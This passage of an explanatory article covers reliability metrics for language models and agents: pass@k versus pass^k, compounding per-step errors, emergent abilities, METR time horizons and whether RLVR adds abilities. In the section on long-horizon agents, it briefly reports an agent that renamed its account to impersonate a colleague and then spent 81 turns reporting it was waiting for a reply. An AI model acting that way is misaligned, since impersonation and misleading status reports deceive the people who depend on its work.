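| Failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| pass^10 | 0.1% | 50% |
| G-Pass@10 with τ = 0.8 | 5.5% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

A is nearly perfect when measured by pass@10 and useless when measured by pass^10, while B is mediocre by both measures. Both sets of results are correct and come from the same attempts.

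The reason is that the two functions have different shapes. The function $1-(1-p)^{10}$ is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 on one question adds 99.9 percentage points to that question's pass@10, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.1. A model therefore scores higher on pass@10 when its successes are spread over many questions. The function $p^{10}$ is convex, flat at first and steep at the end, so the same two increases add 0.1 and 99.9 points, respectively, to pass^10. A model scores higher on this metric when its successes are concentrated on questions that it gets right every time.

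Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of concave and convex functions, turns this into limits. If a model's pass@1 is $m$, then

$$m\le\text{pass@}k\le 1-(1-m)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad m^k\le\text{pass}^k\le m$$

Model A is at the top of the first range and the bottom of the second, and model B is at the opposite ends. Every other model with the same pass@1 falls between them. For $k=2$, pass@2 and pass^2 always rank models with equal pass@1 in opposite orders, because $1-(1-p)^2=2p-p^2$ and so the two metrics add up to twice pass@1. For larger $k$, the orders are often opposite but don't have to be.

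Pass^k describes k attempts at the same question, so pass^8 should not be read as the chance that 8 users in a row all get right answers. In the example, if 10 users each ask a different question, picked at random from a large collection, the chance that all 10 get right answers is pass@1 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%, for both A and B. B's pass^10 of 50% applies only to someone who asks the same question 10 times.

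### One curve behind the metrics

A plot of Cover@τ against $\tau$ shows how many questions a model solves at each level of reliability. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. Their proof starts with one question. The derivative of $1-(1-p)^k$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, and the function is zero at $p=0$, so it equals the integral of its derivative:

$$1-(1-p)^k=\int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

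The integral runs over the thresholds from 0 to $p$, which are the ones that the model reaches on this question. It can run from 0 to 1 instead, with a factor that is 1 when $p\ge\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all questions turns that factor into the share of questions on which $p\ge\tau$, which is Cover@τ. Hence

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

The weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ integrate to 1 and form the Beta(1, k) distribution. For $k=1$ they are equal everywhere, so pass@1 is the area under the curve. For $k=10$, 65% of the weight lies below $\tau=0.1$ and 95% lies below 0.26. Pass@10 therefore depends almost entirely on how many questions the model solves at least occasionally, and barely changes if the model solves them 100% of the time rather than 30%.

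The same steps work for pass^k, since $p^k$ is the integral of $k\tau^{k-1}$ from 0 to $p$. The weights become $k\tau^{k-1}$, the mirror image of the previous ones. Pass@10 and pass^10 are therefore weighted averages of the same curve, with most of the weight at opposite ends. For pass^10, 65% of the weight lies above $\tau=0.9$.

Because all the weights are positive, a model whose Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every $\tau$ also has at least as high a pass@k and pass^k at every $k$, and its failure rate is no higher. Two models can rank differently on these metrics only if their Cover@τ curves cross, as those of A and B do at $\tau=0.5$. A pass@k that is at least as high at every $k$ does not imply a Cover@τ that is at least as high at every $\tau$. A's pass@k is never lower than B's, but B has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold above 0.5, which a researcher who reported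 only pass@k would miss.

### Reporting the distribution of p

Much of the argument over which metric to use goes away if researchers publish how $p$ is distributed over the questions. A list of how many questions had 0 successes, how many had 1, and so on up to $n$ is enough for this, and it lets any reader estimate pass@k and pass^k for every $k$ up to $n$. Readers can then choose the metric that suits their purpose without disagreeing about the data.

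Some disputes remain. The list describes one prompt and one grader, and it can't separate a question that the model never solves from one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts. To go beyond the attempts they have, researchers assume a shape for the distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A question picked at random then has zero successes in $n$ attempts with probability

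$$\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the correlation between two attempts at the same question is $\rho=1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. At a correlation of 0 every question has the same $p$, as for model A, and at a correlation of 1 every $p$ is either 0 or 1, as for model B. Halfway between them, with a mean of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, pass@10 is 82% and pass^10 is 18%.

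These forecasts depend on the assumed distribution of success rates, particularly near zero, where a few hundred attempts provide little information. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found the ordinary beta distribution too rigid for real data and added a third parameter. It also points out that estimates of pass@k at different values of $k$ aren't independent. They come from the same counts, so a smooth curve of 20 points is much weaker evidence than it appears.

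The distribution of $p$ also does not show what the wrong answers were. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning on patient records, notes that neither pass@k nor pass^k separates a system that varies from one that is consistently wrong. It therefore adds verdict agreement, the share of cases on which all k attempts reach the same verdict, right or wrong. Subtracting pass^k from verdict agreement gives the share of cases on which the system makes the same mistake every time. This share matters because a user who checks an answer by asking again would take the repetition as confirmation. These figures cover only cases with a gradeable verdict on every attempt, so a system that often gives no usable verdict may look more reliable than it is.

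### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The formulas so far assume that attempts at a question are independent once the question and settings are fixed. Agents often break this assumption. For example, an agent might always succeed when an online booking service is working and always fail when it is down. If the service is down on one day in five, the agent's long-run success rate is 80%. If all 8 attempts take place on the same day, pass^8 and pass@8 are both 80%, whereas independence would give 16.8% and almost 100% respectively. A researcher who made a thousand attempts in one afternoon would report a success rate of either 100% or 0%.

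*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, proves that the errors always go in these directions. Let $\xi$ stand for a hidden condition that all k attempts share, such as the state of a cache, and let $p(\xi)$ be the success probability under that condition, with an average of $R$. Then

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}\left[p(\xi)^k\right]\ge R^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p(\xi))^k\right]\le 1-(1-R)^k$$

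Jensen's inequality applies to conditions as well as to questions. Shared causes make a run of successes more likely than the formula for independent attempts predicts, and they make repeated tries less helpful.

The paper suggests using the gap between the measured pass^k and $R^k$ as a warning sign. However, it counts task difficulty among the hidden conditions, so over a whole test, most of the gap may only reflect that some tasks are harder than others. This is harmless if researchers compute pass^k for each task and then average. To find a shared cause within a task, researchers have to repeat it on different days or machines and check whether successes cluster.

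A cause of failure that never changes is harder to spot because it looks just like a low $p$. Ambiguous instructions are a common example. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, using a set of tasks called OSWorld. They rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check, then ran each task again. For an agent built on GPT-5, pass^1 rose from 57.6% to 68.1% and pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5 were smaller. One attempt with clear instructions also beat the 64.5% that the GPT-5 agent reached with up to five retries when it was told only that it had failed. The rewritten instructions drew on the grader's own code, so part of the gain may come from hints. Still, many of the original failures had a cause outside the agent that was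 present on every attempt.

Whether failures are independent matters a great deal when trying to show that a model lacks an ability. A hundred independent failures put a tight upper bound on $p$. But if one outage caused all hundred, they are evidence only of the outage, and if one misleading sentence in the instructions caused them, they don't show how the model would perform without it.

Failures on different tasks can also share a cause. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) observes that tasks in the same application have menus and navigation in common, so an agent that can't handle one dialog box may fail many of them. Confidence intervals that treat such tasks as independent are far too narrow. The paper also objects to using pass@k for computer-use agents, because they need to succeed on a single attempt.

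### How far apart the metrics are for 2026 agents

Several teams published results from repeated attempts at the same tasks in 2026, and the scores differ widely between metrics. The largest of these studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), covers 60,000 attempts at the 500 issues of SWE-Bench Verified. Three open models were each run with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and at two temperatures, with ten attempts per issue for every combination. With one of the scaffolds, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

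*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) has 284 tasks of kinds that coding tests usually neglect: answering questions about a large codebase, writing tests and reorganising code. Each agent tried each task three times, and pass^3 scores were between a third and a half of pass@3 scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, each in its maker's own scaffold, had the best average scores, at 43.5% and 41.9%, and both had a pass^3 of 29.2%. A language model did part of the grading, which could have added some inconsistency, but when the researchers had a model grade 30 answers five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the individual criteria.

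*E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use software tools to make exact changes in products, with no partial credit. The best agent it tested, Kimi-K3, completed 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.8% all three times. On OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times per task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%, so on about 42% of the tasks a single attempt could have ended in either success or failure.

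*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks that junior auditors do, with eight attempts at each. The best model had a pass@1 of 69.2% but a pass^8 of 44.4%, meaning it passed 20 of the 45 tasks on all eight attempts.

The last column of the table gives the pass^k each agent would have if every task were equally hard for it, which is pass@1 raised to the power k.

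| Study and agent | k | pass@k | pass@1 | pass^k | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 3 | – | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| *E-Bench*, Kimi-K3 | 3 | 87.6% | 73.8% | 58.8% | 40.2% |
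| Huang and colleagues, best model | 8 | – | 69.2% | 44.4% | 5.2% |

The rows use different tasks and values of $k$, so they can't be used to rank the agents, but they show that real agents lie well between model A and model B. Their pass^k is far above what equally hard tasks would give, because each agent has many tasks that it completes nearly every time. It is also well below pass@1, because on many other tasks the result varies. For $k=3$, this mixture is easy to measure, because pass@3 minus pass^3 equals three times the average of $p(1-p)$. For Kimi-K3 on E-Bench, that average is 0.096, compared with 0.193 if all tasks were equally hard. Roughly half of the variation in its results therefore comes from differences between tasks, and half from differences between attempts at the same task.

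Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't eliminate the variation between attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts at one issue at temperature 0 in which the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. The model then planned to search for a particular piece of code in one attempt and to look through the source code more generally in the other. The first attempt ended with a patch in the wrong place, and the second solved the issue. Lowering the temperature can also reduce scores. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

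Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used software that keeps a model's output from being affected by other work on the computer running the model. Pass^3 rose for two small models and fell for a third, and all three still succeeded at some tasks only some of the time. Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the computer that the agent operates. Cosmetic changes to that computer's environment lowered the pass^3 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

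Most published scores for agents come from a single attempt per task, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. One attempt can't yield pass^k for any $k$ above 1, and it gives only a rough estimate of pass@1. In their data, the best and worst of ten runs by the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that it takes about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a true improvement of 2 points, and 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point.

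## How small failure rates add up over long answers and long tasks

A one-word answer and a 100-step calculation each count as one attempt, but the calculation gives the model 100 chances to go wrong. Suppose that every step has to be right, and that each step succeeds with probability $q$ whatever happened on the steps before it. An attempt with $L$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$p=q^L$$

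which has the same form as pass^k, with steps in place of repeated attempts. If $q$ is 99%, a 100-step attempt succeeds 37% of the time. If $q$ is 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, these two models would score less than one percentage point apart, and many readers would put the difference down to noise. But the better model makes only a tenth as many errors.

A model succeeds half the time when $q^L = 1/2$, which happens at length $L = \ln 2/(-\ln q)$, or roughly $0.69/(1-q)$ when errors are rare.

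| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the length in the last column about ten times greater. So a model's score on short questions can stay almost the same while the length of task it can finish keeps growing.

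The table also shows why repeated failure on a long task doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill each step requires. A model with 95% success per step completes a 100-step calculation 0.6% of the time, so its pass@100 is only 45%, and a tester who makes 100 attempts will more likely than not see only failures. Those failures do show that nobody should rely on the model for the whole calculation.

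### When steps are unequal, linked or repairable

Real tasks rarely meet the formula's assumptions, partly because their steps differ in difficulty. If a model never fails 99 of a task's 100 steps and gets the remaining step right 37% of the time, its overall success rate is about the same as if it got each step right 99% of the time. But the way to improve that rate is to work on the one hard step.

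Steps can also fail for a shared reason, just as whole attempts can. If a model misreads the instructions on one attempt in ten and gets every step of that attempt wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest, its average accuracy per step is 90%. The formula predicts that the model will complete a 100-step task about once in 40,000 attempts, but the model completes it 90% of the time.

Accuracy per step may itself depend on length. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that learned addition from examples with up to 35 digits and were then tested on sums with 40. Models with a single layer were perfectly accurate at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them. If accuracy per digit had stayed the same, five more digits would have made almost no difference. The models had learned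 a method that only worked up to a certain length, so no measurement on shorter sums could have predicted the failure.

The assumption that matters most for agents is that nobody corrects a mistake. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any damage. The formula becomes

$$p=\left[1-(1-q)(1-r)\right]^L$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of success at each step, repairing half of its errors raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. Learning to catch and fix mistakes can therefore help as much as learning to avoid them. This assumes that repairs introduce no new errors and that the agent can undo the damage, which isn't always possible after it sends a payment or an email.

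Repairs also make it harder to measure a task's length. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. Estimating $L$ by counting the steps in a transcript may therefore include steps that were only needed because of errors.

Wang and colleagues looked for errors and repairs in the full records of 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. They used Anthropic's Claude to trace each failure to its origin. Half the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

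A failure may have little to do with the number of steps in a task. For example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so these figures don't show that agents never recover. A run in which an agent repaired its main error would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Agents also didn't cause some of the failures. Of the 58 failed runs by one of the systems, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

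### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Compounding is central to a dispute about how abilities develop as models grow. On some tests, small models score close to zero or no better than chance, but scores rise sharply beyond a certain model size. Researchers call such abilities emergent. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sharp rise often comes from how the tests are scored.

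Schaeffer and colleagues' main example is arithmetic. When a model adds two four-digit numbers, exact-match scoring gives it credit only if every digit of the sum is right. Suppose the sum has five digits, and three successively larger models get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Accuracy per digit rises steadily, but the exact-match scores are 3%, 17% and 59%. With a 20-digit answer they would be practically 0%, 0.1% and 12%, which looks like an ability that only the largest model has. When they instead counted the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, the jump became a gradual improvement.

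The same effect follows from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Losses add up over an answer, so the probability of the whole answer is $e^{-\text{total loss}}$. If the average loss per token falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the chance of producing a particular 100-token answer rises from 0.005% to 37%.

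Compounding over tokens can't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 12 tests for more than 30 models of different sizes, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss on the training text fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

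Two of those four tests are multiple choice, so the model has only a single letter to get right. Du and colleagues also rescored these two tests with two continuous measures. The probability that the model gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss passed the same threshold, then rose. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this score can improve without the model getting better at the task, because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options.

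This is a real objection to the view that a continuous measure will always remove the jump. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, where scores leave the chance level at a particular point and then climb gradually. Their result also doesn't rule out compounding inside the model, since an exam question may require several facts or inferences before the model can choose a letter.

Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation. They trained hundreds of small addition models at each size, whereas researchers usually train only one because training is expensive. The models of each size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size. Someone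 who followed a single seed across sizes might see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

They then replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous error score, the largest loss on any token of each answer, averaged over the examples. The two groups remained, so the gap between them isn't just an effect of requiring every digit to be right.

The pattern also appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, in 80 different ways. They then trained each version further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the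 loss and was statistically significant.

A model that scores near zero on a four-option test isn't giving valid answers, so much of this split is about answer format rather than knowledge. Format seems less likely to explain the bend that Du and colleagues found, because scores on another of their multiple-choice tests, which used a similar prompt, improved smoothly from the start. They suspect that the two tests differ because of how hard their questions are.

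A sudden rise in exact-match scores on long answers is poor evidence of a sudden new ability, because compounding would produce such a rise even if every step improved smoothly. But some thresholds remain when the measure changes. In Zhao's experiments, an individual model either has learned a method or has not, although the chance of learning it changes gradually with size. The addition models also needed a minimum number of layers, below which none of them learned to handle the longer sums.

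### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore measures length by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experts attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR normally takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

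$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The horizon at any other success rate $\tau$ is

$$h_\tau=h\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is thus $h$ multiplied by $(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. A forum comment by tdo (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. The ratio between the two horizons is typical. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's paper introducing the measure, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

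That gap is wider than $q^L$ predicts. If GPT-5 had a constant risk of a fatal error for each minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, not 25. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate at a two-hour horizon is therefore an average over tasks the agent reliably completes, tasks it reliably fails and tasks it completes only some of the time.

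METR doesn't report the horizon at 99%, which many people would like to know. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. For GPT-5, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, while assuming a constant risk of failure per minute gives 2 minutes.

Faulty tasks shorten the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. Suppose one task in ten, at every length, were impossible because of a mistake in the test. To pass 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to pass 89% of the sound ones. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to about 11, and the 50% horizon from 137 minutes to 104. No agent could reach 99% at any length, because only 90% of the tasks could be passed.

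### What the threshold changes

If $\beta$ is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double equally fast. METR does describe the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

The 50% and 80% horizons can still give different impressions of a single release. According to tdo, OpenAI's earlier o3 had horizons of 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 improved on these by about half at 50% and a quarter at 80%. Differences of this size may only be noise, particularly at 80%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. The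 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 both fall in this range, where success hardly changes with task length, so a small change in the success rate can move them a long way. For the same reason, extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate of time horizons has changed far more over time than it differs between thresholds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the published version of METR's paper, reported that 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, which correspond to a higher $q$ and a higher $r$ in the formulas above. In January 2026, after METR (2026) had enlarged its set of tasks, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days (about 6.4 months). By November,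 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. It reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it would now be about 5 hours.

The horizon lengths are much less certain than their trend. METR warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours because it had too few tasks that long. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The estimates also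 depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on the human completion times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. However, METR's human experts may have been stronger on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

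### Horizons on real work

Tasks that a program can grade are cleaner than most jobs. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is enormous. Naam takes 26.7 hours as the 80% horizon of the best models in September 2026 and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

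The comparison probably overstates the gap. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was converted from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. It is about as long as the best 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured two months later. With an 80% horizon of 5 hours instead, the ratio to OpenAI's figure would be about 25. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios are 33 and 41. The gap is still large, but some of it may come from tasks that no agent could have completed, an objection Naam also discusses.

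OpenAI's results look better at a lower success threshold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours without human help. If these tasks are the same kind of work as those behind Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes, a logistic curve through both points has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about 11 times as long. On METR's tasks the ratio is about 5. A wider mixture of work would produce a flatter curve like this, and OpenAI's tasks vary widely. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models (inference). On work this mixed, the kind of task may predict success better than its length.

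## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is one of the main ways to make a model more reliable, and so to extend its time horizon. Developers used it on a large scale for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts each training question several times without being given a worked solution, an automatic grader checks the answers, and the training program makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Many researchers expected RLVR to teach models new ways of reasoning, much as reinforcement learning led Go programs to new strategies. Researchers now disagree about whether it does, and the disagreement is largely about what pass@k shows.

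GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts at the same question. If one attempt in a group of 8 succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the failures. If all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has only a 4% chance of at least one success in a group of 8, so with GRPO a model learns mostly from questions it can already answer occasionally.

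### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. Their main base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another team had trained the RLVR versions of these models with GRPO on school and competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The study used six mathematics tests, ranging from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to the 2024 AIME, and also compared models on programming problems and on mathematics with images.

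The researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompt, with no worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens. They sampled 128 answers per question on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC contests, then calculated pass@k with the unbiased formula.

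The RLVR models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On the AIME, one RLVR model led its base model by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind at larger k. Results on programming and image problems showed a similar reversal.

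The distribution of success probabilities explains the crossing. On Minerva, RLVR increased the number of questions that the 7B model almost always solved and reduced the number that it solved 10% or 20% of the time. But it also increased the number that the model failed in all 128 attempts, a result compatible with a success probability of up to about 2%. Training had concentrated the model's successes on fewer questions, which raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k at large k.

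Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it as training progressed. The base model had a pass@1 of 9.9% on the training questions and a pass@256 of 67.2%. After 150 steps of GRPO the figures were 26.1% and 66.3%, and after 450 steps they were 42.5% and 64.3%. On unseen questions of the same kind, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

Their summary, that base models consistently win at large k on all benchmarks, slightly overstates their results. When they compared six RLVR algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models beat the base model at pass@256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. GRPO's lead was gone by training step 300. Moderate training seems to leave pass@256 roughly unchanged, and the clearer losses come with longer training.

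Raising the temperature undoes only a little of the loss. When the researchers raised it until the trained models' output was as varied as the base models', the trained models improved slightly but still did worse than the base models.

By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, can raise the whole pass@k curve. A 7B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k, so failing this test isn't an inevitable result of training.

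### From a rare success to an existing ability

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what its RLVR version can do. They argue that if the base model solves a question within k attempts, it must already have a realistic chance of producing a correct line of reasoning. RLVR reinforces attempts that the model produces itself, so when the trained model solves the question more often, training has made that reasoning more frequent, but the ability was already there. If the trained model also solves no question that the base model can't, then training has added no abilities.

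The sets of solved questions fit this account fairly well. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But blind guessing gets 64% of AIME questions right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the base model's 23 would be weak evidence of ability unless its reasoning were also checked. In a sample of programming problems, which are much harder to guess, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

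To check whether correct answers were just guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind them on questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such questions and produced at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed 12 questions that looked easy to guess because the base model sometimes answered them correctly without any reasoning. The base model had a correct chain for 5 of 6 hard questions, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6.

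These checks make it unlikely that the base model's rare successes were mostly luck, and they give no sign that it guessed more than the trained model did. But the AIME sample is tiny, and the standard was generous. One problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. In the answer that the paper prints as an example of correct reasoning, the model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound despite these errors, but a strict reader might not count the answer as a success.

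The claim that all the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model rests partly on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t)\right)$$

where $P(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Yue and colleagues collected 16 answers from the trained model to each of two AIME problems and found that the base model's perplexity on them was as low as on its own more typical answers.

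Two problems are a narrow basis for a claim about all reasoning, and perplexity, which averages over tokens, can hide a single very unlikely step. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one step that the base model would take once in a million attempts. That step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 1.4%. The trained model's answers could therefore have low perplexity under the base model and still contain a step that the base model would practically never take.

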